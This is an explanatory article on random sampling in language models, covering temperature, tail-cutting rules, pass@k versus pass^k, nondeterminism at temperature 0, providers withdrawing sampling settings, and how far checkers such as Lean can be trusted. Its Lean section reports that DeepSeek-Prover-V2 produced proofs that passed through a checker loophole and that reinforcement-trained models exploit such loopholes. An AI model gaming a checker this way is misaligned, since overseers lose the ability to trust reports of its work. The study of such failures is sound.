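# When random sampling from AI models is safe, and how that depends on checking the outcome

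## How models choose outputs at random, and how the results are counted

In machine learning, sampling means drawing an output at random according to the probabilities that a model assigns to possible outputs. Language models sample every word they write, and many game-playing programs sample when they search for a move. Because repeated attempts differ, one of them may contain a rare good answer that a fixed procedure would never reach, but sampling also occasionally produces a bad one. The danger depends largely on whether the output is checked before it is used. A faulty proof that a proof-checking program rejects only wastes some computing time, whereas a faulty payment order sent straight to a bank loses someone money.

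Whoever sets up such a system must decide how much randomness to allow and what to count as success. Both decisions depend on fairly simple arithmetic.

### From scores to a random draw

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

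p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding the same number to every score changes nothing. A low temperature stretches the gaps and a high one shrinks them. With three tokens that score 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out as follows (rounded, so a row may add up to 101):

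| Temperature | Token scoring 2 | Token scoring 1 | Token scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

Raising the temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, but the least likely token gains the most proportionally. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3, where it would continue with something else about two times in three.

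At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that coding agents still vary from run to run at this setting. Favoring probable text also doesn't guarantee good text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2, an early model that is small by present standards, continue passages using beam search, which keeps several highly probable partial texts and extends them. The output fell into loops that were hard to leave, because each repetition of a phrase made the next one more likely. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish instead, which Holtzman and colleagues blamed on an "unreliable tail" of tokens that are each improbable but together carry too much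 probability.

### Cutting off the tail

The usual remedy is to discard the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used the top 10, on the grounds that a very unlikely word can damage the rest of a story because such mistakes did not appear in the model's training data. But a fixed k works poorly when one context allows hundreds of reasonable words and the next allows two. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

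Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p sampling, which keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. In the rainbow sentence at temperature 3, a fraction of 0.1 puts the cutoff at 3.44%, which excludes "water" at 3.4% and leaves only "light" and "sunlight". Top-p at 0.9 also keeps "water", "sunshine" and "moisture".

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero true probability. This rules out impossible continuations, but the remaining ones can still be wrong.

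It is doubtful that min-p beats the older rules. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-analysed the human ratings used to support min-p and found a significant advantage in only 1 of 12 comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. They also ran nine models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, at 31 temperatures. Min-p did no better than the other rules when they tried the same number of settings for each. Its clearest advantage appears at high temperatures, where every method does worse. In Nguyen and colleagues' own GSM8K results for Mistral 7B, min-p scored 18.4% and top-p 0.7% at temperature 1.5, but both scored about 35% at temperature 0.7. For ordinary use, the choice of rule seems to matter much less than the temperature.

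Software can apply temperature before or after the cut, and this order can matter more than the choice of cutting rule. Two systems with the same listed settings can therefore carry quite different risks. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the min-p team switched from one order to the other between two human studies. In the three-token example, with top-p at 0.9 and temperature 2, applying temperature first gives probabilities of 51%, 31% and 19%. All three tokens are needed to reach 90%, so the least likely one keeps its 19% chance. If the cut comes first, the top two tokens already hold 91%, so the third is removed.

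Computers sample using an algorithm that turns a starting number, the random seed, into a long series of random-looking numbers. The same seed and the same probabilities give the same samples. Fixing the seed doesn't change the chance of a bad sample, so Schaeffer and colleagues averaged their scores over three seeds.

### Small risks over many tokens

Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of permanently derailing the answer. Over 200 tokens, the chance of derailment is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Over 1,000 tokens, it is about 63%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the general rule that the chance of success is (1 − ε)^N when each of N steps fails independently with probability ε and the answer is right only if every step is right.

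Temperature directly affects ε. In the rainbow sentence, "water" has a probability of 0.1% at temperature 1 and 3.4% at temperature 3. If the probability of a derailing token rose by the same amount at every step, the chance of failure would reach one in two after 20 tokens. Measured scores can drop this sharply too. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B sampled without any cut-off scored 29.6% on GSM8K at temperature 0.7, 17.5% at 1 and zero at 1.5.

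Critics of language models have used the same formula to predict a hard limit on how reliable long outputs can be, since a 1% error rate per token would leave only 37% of 100-token texts correct. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that errors are neither uniform nor independent. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended on distant context, and argue that these tokens determine whether a text is coherent. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found a similar imbalance in written-out reasoning. At most positions the next token is nearly certain (a word ending, a bit of code), while a minority of "forking tokens" determine which direction the reasoning takes.

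This objection counts against the forecast, but the arithmetic still holds. If only 20 of the 200 tokens can derail the answer, at 0.1% each, the total risk is 2%. If those 20 carry 1% each, the total is 18% again. Length has a different effect, however, because a text can double in length without doubling the number of tokens that can derail it. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and their error rates together on one benchmark, so their claim that risk rises more slowly with length is a hypothesis. Still, current models write long, coherent texts, which is hard to explain if the error rate per token is constant.

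### The likeliest token and the likeliest answer

A low temperature steers a model toward the most likely next token, which may not lead to the most likely complete answer. Karan and Du (2025) prove this in *Reasoning with Sampling* and give a two-token example, adapted here with round numbers. An answer starts with A 40% of the time and with B 60% of the time. A has only one continuation, while B has three equally likely ones. The most likely complete answer is therefore the one that starts with A, at 40%, against 20% for each of the others. Greedy decoding never returns it because it always picks B as the first token. At temperature 0.5, its chance falls to 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²), or 31%, and at lower temperatures it falls further.

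The power distribution, as Karan and Du call it, favours the more probable complete answers by raising each answer's probability to a power α above one and rescaling once over all answers. With α = 2, the counterpart of temperature 0.5, the answer starting with A gets 0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or 57%. Temperature adjusts token probabilities at each position without accounting for what may follow each token. The power distribution does account for this, but it takes a lot of computation. Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so programs must approximate the distribution by generating and weighting many candidates.

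The extra computation can improve accuracy. Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sharpen Without Search* that a model can give the correct answer a higher probability than any single wrong answer and still usually return a wrong one, because the wrong answers are more probable in total. On 250 competition maths problems, one model scored 66.8% with a single answer and 79.2% when a sampler, without using a checker, weighed sixteen candidates by the probability of each whole answer.

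Researchers disagree about why power sampling works. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that the samplers never get close to the power distribution and only keep high-probability text. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on a 500-problem maths test was 39.0% with plain sampling, 63.1% at temperature 0.25 and 70.6% with a power sampler. A crude method that periodically kept the most probable partial answers reached 70.0%. On graduate-level science questions, the power sampler gained the same model little beyond low temperature (31.4% against 31.9%). When Talwar and colleagues trained the base model to match the power distribution more faithfully, it collapsed into very short answers, since short texts have higher total probability. The text a model rates most probable can be short or repetitive rather than true.

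### Checkers, and two ways to count success

A checker is anything that judges a finished output, such as a program that verifies formal proofs, a suite of software tests, a second model that assigns scores, or a person. The simplest checkers only accept or reject the output. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, defines its checker as a function that takes the system's state before and after the agent's work as input and returns 1 or 0.

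A checker can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a wrong output that passes, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that pass. A false rejection is a correct output that fails. A false rejection usually leads to another attempt, while a false acceptance puts a wrong output into use. Real checkers differ greatly in how often they make each kind of error.

Whether a checker exists also decides how to count success over repeated attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

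pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, also known as coverage, and

pass^k = p^k

is the chance that all k succeed, or repeated success. Take p = 30% and k = 10. Pass@10 is then about 97%, and pass^10 is about 0.0006%. Someone with a checker that can pick out the success should look at the 97%. Someone who uses every attempt, say by letting an agent serve ten customers with the same request, should look at the other number. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for customer service for this reason: pass@k measures the discovery of solutions, and a customer gets only one attempt.

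In practice nobody knows p. A tester runs a task n times, counts c successes and estimates

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use this form for pass@k because putting c/n into the simple formula gives a biased estimate. With 3 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass@5 is 91.7% and the estimate of pass^5 is zero. That zero only reflects that three successes cannot fill five places. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives a related warning for pass@k: a task with no observed successes yields an estimate of zero with an estimated standard error of zero, and its true success rate may still be above zero.

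Calculating pass@k or pass^k takes repeated runs of each task, because an average success rate doesn't show how success varies between tasks. If an agent always succeeds on half its tasks and never on the rest, its pass@10 and pass^10 are both 50%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task has the same average, but its pass@10 is 99.9% and its pass^10 is 0.1%. Real agents fall in between. In Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on one attempt and about 25% of the time on all of eight. Raising 61% to the eighth power would have predicted 2%. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 34.4% on one attempt for a coding agent, 52.9% for at least one success in five, and 15.5% for five out of five. Calculating the last two from the 34.4% average would have given 88% and 0.5%.

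The best temperature depends on the measure. Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100 in one of their smaller code-writing models, because a hundred attempts at a low temperature are similar and mostly fail together. A low temperature is not always better for a single attempt. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while another did equally well at 0.2 and 0.

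Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that already knows the tests and picks the best of k samples. Their strongest model solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to pick a sample, and 44.5% when they picked the sample with the highest average token probability.

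## Finding out which randomness can be controlled

People who want predictable output from a language model usually start by setting the temperature to 0. This reduces the variation, but the same request can still get different answers. By late 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had also stopped accepting temperature settings on many of their models. Anyone setting up a system therefore has to find out which settings still work and where the rest of the variation comes from.

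### Why temperature 0 doesn't give identical answers

Computers round each number to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports an experiment that added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the exact sum was zero.

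Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because a machine that always adds in the same order always makes the same rounding errors. Thinking Machines argue against most of the popular theory that the order varies because a graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of calculations at once and might add up the results in whatever order they finish. Multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time, and the calculations behind each token normally contain no step that depends on which part finishes first.

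What changes the order is the number of other people using the server:

1. The server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and runs them through the model together, as a batch. A busy server has larger batches.
2. The GPU software adds differently depending on the batch size. In a large batch, each core can do a whole sum by itself. In a small one some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a sum among several cores and then combines their partial totals.
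3. A different order of addition means different rounding, which slightly shifts the scores of the tokens.
4. If two tokens were almost tied, the shift can swap them. Greedy decoding then takes the other token, and the model writes the rest of the answer as a continuation of a different text.

No information passes from one user's request to another's. If someone replayed all the requests in the same batches, the server would give the same answers. But a customer sees only their own request and can't control the others, so the result looks random to them. Fixing the random seed doesn't help much, because the probabilities themselves change with the batch.

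To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The temperature was 0 and each answer was 1,000 tokens long. They got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

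Both are true, so this split did no harm. Few near-ties are needed to produce 80 versions, since seven independent two-way splits would allow 128. In a coding agent, though, a near-tie may determine which file the agent opens next, which could partly explain why the agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues varied at temperature 0.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The fix is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations in the model that add up long lists of numbers. For matrix multiplication, they used one procedure for all batch sizes, which made it about 20% slower than the standard library. Attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, was harder to change. Standard software splits the list of earlier tokens into as many equal parts as will keep the GPU busy, for example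 1,000 entries into four parts of 250. The new version fixes the size of the parts instead (three of 256 and one of 232), so the splits always fall in the same places.

With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Thinking Machines then measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using one GPU to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than the standard. Thinking Machines attributed much of the slowdown to code it had not yet optimised, so the method could probably be made faster.

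Rounding differences can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task and learns from the ones that earn a reward. The standard method assumes that the program generating the attempts and the program doing the learning compute the same probabilities. When Thinking Machines trained a model on maths problems without correcting the small mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through. Training ran smoothly when the two programs' probabilities matched exactly, although a standard statistical correction for the mismatch also worked.

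Batch invariance guarantees the same result only on the same hardware and software versions, and only the people who run the server can install it. It also doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. Repeatable output is very useful for tracking down a bug, but if a checker rejects an answer from a fully repeatable system, repeating the request returns the same answer.

### Providers withdraw the settings

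Most customers don't run the server, and they can no longer change some settings that they used to control. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). Starting with that model, a request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value returns an error, according to Anthropic's migration guide. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* extends the restriction to those models.

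Google was less strict with Gemini 3.6 Flash, released on July 21, 2026, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These models ignore the three settings, though Google warns that future generations will return an error if a request sets them. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives the fixed values as temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64. The customer therefore gets the model's own probabilities with a moderate cut to the tail. The order in which temperature and the cut are applied no longer matters, because a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

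OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings whenever reasoning is on, which means the model works through the problem in writing before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run with reasoning off. Some of the other models can, so developers using those can keep both settings if they turn reasoning off.

| Models | A custom temperature or top-p | Main remaining control |
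|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Has no effect | Thinking level |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5.1 | Returns an error | Effort |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unsupported | Reasoning effort |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Unsupported while reasoning is on | Reasoning effort, including none |

An error for an unsupported setting is annoying, but it is safer than having the setting silently ignored. A developer who sends temperature 0 to Gemini 3.6 Flash gets normal-looking answers sampled at 1.0. The same thing can happen with Claude through an intermediary. Anthropic's own service rejects the settings on Claude Opus 4.7, but OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, describes them as ignored. A developer can test a setting by sending one prompt twenty times at temperature 0 and twenty times at the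 highest value allowed. If both sets of answers vary equally, the setting probably does nothing.

The companies have given little explanation, and OpenAI's guide gives none. Anthropic recommends steering the model with prompts and notes that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs", which fits the Feynman experiment. Google tells developers who want more consistent output to write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing text that precedes the user's request.

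A long complaint on Google's developer forum, *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, says that customer service in regulated industries, automated software testing and data extraction need a low temperature, while marketing copy needs a higher one. It says game dialogue needs randomness that developers can tune, so that characters seem natural without being erratic. It also says researchers can't replicate a study or test a model's safety at several temperatures if the provider fixes the setting. The post is not fully reliable, because its comparison table shows Claude Opus 4.8 with full control over sampling, which Anthropic had already removed. The poster later explained that the data came from Gemini.

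The objection that test suites need exactly the same text every time is weak, because temperature 0 never guaranteed that. But a low temperature did make answers more alike, which is often enough for a support chatbot. Another developer in the thread starts every test of a new model at temperature 0 to see what a change in the instructions does. With sampling fixed at 1.0, the same comparison takes many runs per version. The people who wanted more variety have perhaps lost the most, because asking a model to be creative is a poor substitute for changing its probabilities.

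### Why a low temperature can hurt a reasoning model

Before Google withdrew the temperature setting, Google Cloud "strongly" recommended keeping it at the default of 1.0 for Gemini 3, warning that lower values could cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex maths and reasoning. It said that Gemini 3's reasoning is optimised for the default, but gave no measurements.

Lowering the temperature can make it harder for a model to escape a loop. Suppose that a model has started to repeat itself and has a 10% chance of breaking the loop after each round. At temperature 1, the chance that it is still looping after 20 rounds is 0.9^20, or 12%. At temperature 0.5, the chance of escape in each round falls to 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²), or 1.2%, and the chance that it is still looping after 20 rounds rises to 78%. At temperature 0 it never escapes, unless the growing text itself changes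 which token is most likely. If each repetition also makes the next more likely, as Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2, the real chances of escape are lower than these. Reasoning models write very long texts before answering, so they have more opportunities to fall into a loop.

The same arithmetic applies to corrections. If a model has made a mistake and the token that would start a correction has a 10% probability, a low temperature makes the correction much less likely.

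Still, a low temperature can help some models. In tests by Talwar and colleagues, it greatly improved the maths score of a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Companies then put base models through post-training, which shifts probability toward good answers by rewarding them. Plausibly, a low temperature helps a base model by causing some of the same shift, so it has less to offer a post-trained model. Google's advice fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that agents don't all react alike.

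### What is left to adjust

Google and Anthropic both recommend instructions as the replacement. Instructions can change what a model is likely to write far more than temperature can, but they don't set a known amount of randomness, and models differ in how closely they follow them. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than its predecessor. One developer in the Gemini thread calls Gemini's system instructions "an almost dead parameter".

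Structured output gives firmer control over the format of an answer by holding the model to a template that the developer defines. A template can require a date in a certain field, though the date may still be wrong. Developers have lost two other firm controls. Google and Anthropic now reject prefilling, in which the developer settles the earliest choices by writing the first words of the model's answer. Developers can also no longer force Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5 to use a particular tool, as Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains.

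Reasoning effort controls how much a model writes to itself before answering, so it is not a substitute for temperature, though it can look like one. Anthropic presents it as a trade between capability and cost, with five levels from low to max, and cautions that the top level can lead to overthinking on simple tasks. Anthropic gives no figures for how much the answers vary at each level, so a customer who cares about consistency has to measure that.

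The effort level is worth setting explicitly because the default differs between models. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, and Anthropic notes that the newer model tends to think more per turn at the same level. A model can also seem to change while its name stays the same. Axios reported weeks of complaints that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, though Anthropic denied making any changes to free up computing power for other projects.

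Someone who wants variety can send the same request many times in parallel and get a fresh sample each time. How useful this is depends on how much variety post-training has left. In a common form of post-training, the model is rewarded for outputs that score well and penalised for drifting away from the original model. The ideal result of that trade-off is

p_new(y) = p_old(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

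where p_old(y) and p_new(y) are the probabilities of output y before and after, r(y) is its reward, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Take four answers that start at 25% each, one of which earns a reward one point higher than the others. With β = 1, it rises to 48%. With β = 0.2 it rises to 98%, and each of the others falls to about 0.7%. Any one of those others, which used to appear in one draw out of four, now has only about a 48% chance of appearing at all in 100 draws.

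Under the formula, answers with equal rewards also keep their relative shares, so a reward that only separates right from wrong should preserve the variety among correct answers, at least in the ideal case. A reward based on what people like will narrow the range of answers wherever people share a taste. Customers can't easily tell how far this has gone in a particular commercial model, because it depends on rewards and penalties they don't see.

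Raising the temperature used to restore some variety. If the four answers in the example were single tokens, a temperature of 2 would lower the favourite's probability from 98% to 80%. With the setting fixed, a customer has to change the request. One way is to ask for several different answers at once, so that the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. Another is to vary the prompt, for instance by asking for a proof by induction in one request and a proof by contradiction in the next. The forum complaint calls prompt variations a crude and costly workaround, which is fair, but the developer does know exactly what changed. Using models from several companies also adds differences in training data and rewards, though the models can still make the same mistakes.

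Only people who run an open-weight model on their own machines still have all the controls. They can set the temperature, the cut and the seed, and install batch-invariant software if they need exact repetition. They can also see the probability of each token, which OpenAI doesn't return while reasoning is on. Without those probabilities, a customer can't use the power samplers that Karan and Du describe, or pick the sample with the highest average token probability, as Chen and colleagues did.

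## Judging whether a checker can be relied on

Developers who can't control a model's randomness can still control what happens to each output before anyone uses it. If a reliable checker stops the bad outputs, it hardly matters how often the model produces them. This argument for sampling freely rests on five premises:

1. The checker examines every output before anyone uses it.
2. Wrong outputs rarely pass.
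3. The checker tests for what the user wants.
4. Generating and checking an output have no side effects.
5. Rejecting an output is cheap.

When all five hold, more randomness costs only computing time. Each of them can fail, though, even in formal mathematics, where checking is strictest.

A system can report success on an output that never reached its checker. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people and AI models write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Versions before 4.20.0 sometimes reported success on a theorem that had never reached the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs.

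Wrong outputs pass easily when there are too few tests. A program that gives a wrong result on one input in 1,000 has a 90% chance (0.999^100) of passing 100 randomly chosen tests. The more faulty programs a model submits, the more likely it is that at least one passes.

The checker may also test for something other than what the user needs. *who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a file-compression library with a correctness proof in Lean. Automated testing still found that the library used a size written in the file without checking it. A specially made 156-byte file could also trigger a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. The proofs were valid, but they covered neither problem.

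Side effects can do harm before the checker returns a result. Lean proofs may contain small programs that run while Lean builds the proof. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the official Lean Language Reference, warns that these programs can perform arbitrary actions, so a malicious file could take over the machine checking it. Likewise, an agent that deletes a customer's files has done the damage before anyone reviews its work.

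Rejecting outputs can be expensive too. *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave models up to $50 to prove or disprove each of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them at an average cost of $10. The other 345 attempts could have cost up to $17,250 in total, more than ten times as much as the successes. Time can also be limited. A self-driving car that rejects every planned path still has to do something in the next second.

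### Why checking is often easier than producing

Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. The producer has to search through many candidates, while the checker looks at only one. This difference is called the generation-verification gap.

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the gap also determines what models can learn. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He lists five properties that make this training easier: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the result of the check closely tracks the solution's true quality, and solutions are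 easy to rank.

Of these properties, only agreement on what is good and a close match with true quality make a checker safe. The other three make search faster. A quick but inaccurate checker is a poor safeguard because a model can try huge numbers of candidates until the checker wrongly accepts one.

In some of Wei's examples, the gap disappears or reverses. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and it would take years to find out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people. Wei's website example is more doubtful. Engineers may need years to build something like Instagram, and any user can quickly see whether it seems to work. But users can't confirm that it is free of security holes, because that depends on how it handles every possible input, including the ones an attacker would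 choose.

Claims about every possible case can be impossible to check in general. For example, no procedure can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. But someone who needs a program that stops can reject any doubtful one and ask for another. A checker can work the same way by requiring evidence with each answer and rejecting any answer whose evidence it can't verify. Rute (2025) proposed on the Lean community's chat forum that a checker may make a few false rejections but should make no false acceptances.

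Formal proof meets this standard better than anything else. Adamczewski points out that most open problems in mathematics, as usually stated, have no generation-verification gap, because they call for a general argument rather than an object, such as a graph, that a program can test. Requiring the argument as a Lean proof creates the gap, because a program can check the proof. It also lets a model resolve a false conjecture by proving its negation, whereas a search for an object that doesn't exist never succeeds.

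In other fields, how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one often depends on preparation. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests makes code nearly as easy to check. *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own tests from those that need privileged information, such as an answer key. Developers can train a model on problems of the second kind, but users mostly ask it questions whose answers they don't have.

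### Comparing the checkers

| Checker | How a wrong output can pass | Cost of a check | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof kernel | The kernel has a bug, or the formal statement is not what its author meant | Usually seconds of computing | Claims that someone has stated formally |
| Answer key | The final answer is right but the reasoning is wrong, or the model guessed | Almost nothing once the key exists | Questions that someone has already answered |
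| Test suite | The error affects only inputs that nobody tested | Seconds to hours of computing | Programs, on the tested inputs |
| Simulator | The output works only because the simulation differs from reality | Seconds to days of computing | Plans and designs for well-understood settings |
| Reward model | The output has features that usually go with quality | One run of a model | Outputs similar to its training data |
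| Model judge | The error is persuasive, or the judge would make it too | One or more runs of a model | Almost anything, with varying accuracy |
| Human review | The reviewer is tired, rushed or not expert enough | Minutes to weeks of paid work | Whatever the reviewer understands |

The false acceptance rate depends on the outputs as well as the checker, so no single rate fits a whole row of the table. A guess on a four-option multiple-choice question matches the answer key one time in four, while a guess at a ten-digit number almost never does. Reward models require particular caution because choosing the highest-scoring output favours outputs that the model scores too highly.

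Hand-written checkers are easy to get wrong. Adamczewski describes HorizonMath, a set of open problems whose checker accepts a proposed formula if it matches a known number to high precision. A formula that simply contains the number would pass, so HorizonMath needs a language model to reject such answers. FrontierMath: Open Problems, a similar collection, removed two problems in July 2026 because their checkers might have failed to recognise correct solutions.

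Model judges can examine almost any text, but they miss many errors that an exact checker catches. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 pairs, each with a correct Lean proof and a wrong one. The wrong proofs change a single detail, add misleading comments, imitate common mistakes, pad the argument or use Python instead of Lean. Lean rejects all of them automatically. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model judge, gave the correct proof the higher score in 70.1% of pairs. When it compared the two proofs directly, it chose the correct one in both orders in 59.8% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. Newer models would probably do better.

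Skill at writing proofs didn't help with judging them. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, scored 13.7% and 9.4% on the same two tests. A judge that gives both proofs the same score also fails the pair, so these low figures don't mean that the model preferred wrong proofs. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that such models learn to produce correct proofs without learning to detect errors.

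### How unproved theorems got through in Lean

A Lean user writes a statement and then a proof, usually with tactics, which are commands that build parts of the proof automatically. Lean translates the result into a detailed low-level form, and the kernel checks every step of it. If a faulty tactic produces a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it. Users can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean then prints a warning.

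*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how this protection failed before Lean 4.20.0. The tactic apply?, which searches for known theorems that could complete a step, could leave a hidden "sorry" in the proof without logging an error. If the proof also contained a certain kind of type error, Lean stopped before it sent the theorem to the kernel, so it never printed the warning. Anyone who looked only for error messages would have counted the proof as successful.

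At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed the checker this way. One was for a 2005 Putnam problem that asks for a proof that a × b is at most n. The model restated the inequality using a different type of number and called `apply?` on the new version, so the proof left out the entire argument.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that models trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for a claim that general, but the mechanism is plausible, because a training program that relies on Lean's error messages rewards a false success as much as a real one.

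The command native_decide creates a different weakness. Some proofs require a long calculation, such as testing every number up to a million, which the kernel can do only slowly. With native_decide, Lean compiles the calculation into a fast program, runs it and accepts the result. The user must then trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel. They must also trust every programmer who has told Lean to run a faster substitute for some function, because Lean doesn't check that the two agree. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, compiler bugs and faulty substitutes have both led to proofs of False, Lean's name for a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

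Lean records this extra trust as an axiom, an assumption accepted without proof, and the command #print axioms lists every axiom behind a theorem. An ordinary proof uses at most three, called propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound. If the list includes sorryAx, part of the proof is missing. Since version 4.29.0, native_decide has added a separate axiom for each calculation, with "_native" in its name, so an auditor can count the calculations that were accepted without proof.

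### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, which contain about 10,000 problems, though many appear in several versions. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced proof of a defect, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a contradiction among its assumptions. About half of these cases came from the ProverBench collection.

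One problem concerns a sequence of numbers a_1, a_2, a_3, .... For every positive n, the terms a_d for all the divisors d of n add up to 2^n, and the task is to prove that n divides a_n. The Lean version also includes n = 0. Lean gives zero an empty list of divisors, so the sum is 0, but the assumption requires it to be 2^0, which is 1. No sequence can satisfy this, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, so a model can "solve" the problem without any number theory. Translators can also make mistakes because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero.

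A system that searches hard for proofs is good at finding such mistranslations, because a weakened statement is easier to prove. The AI system Aristotle solved problem 124 from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but in a weaker form than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A surprisingly short proof is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

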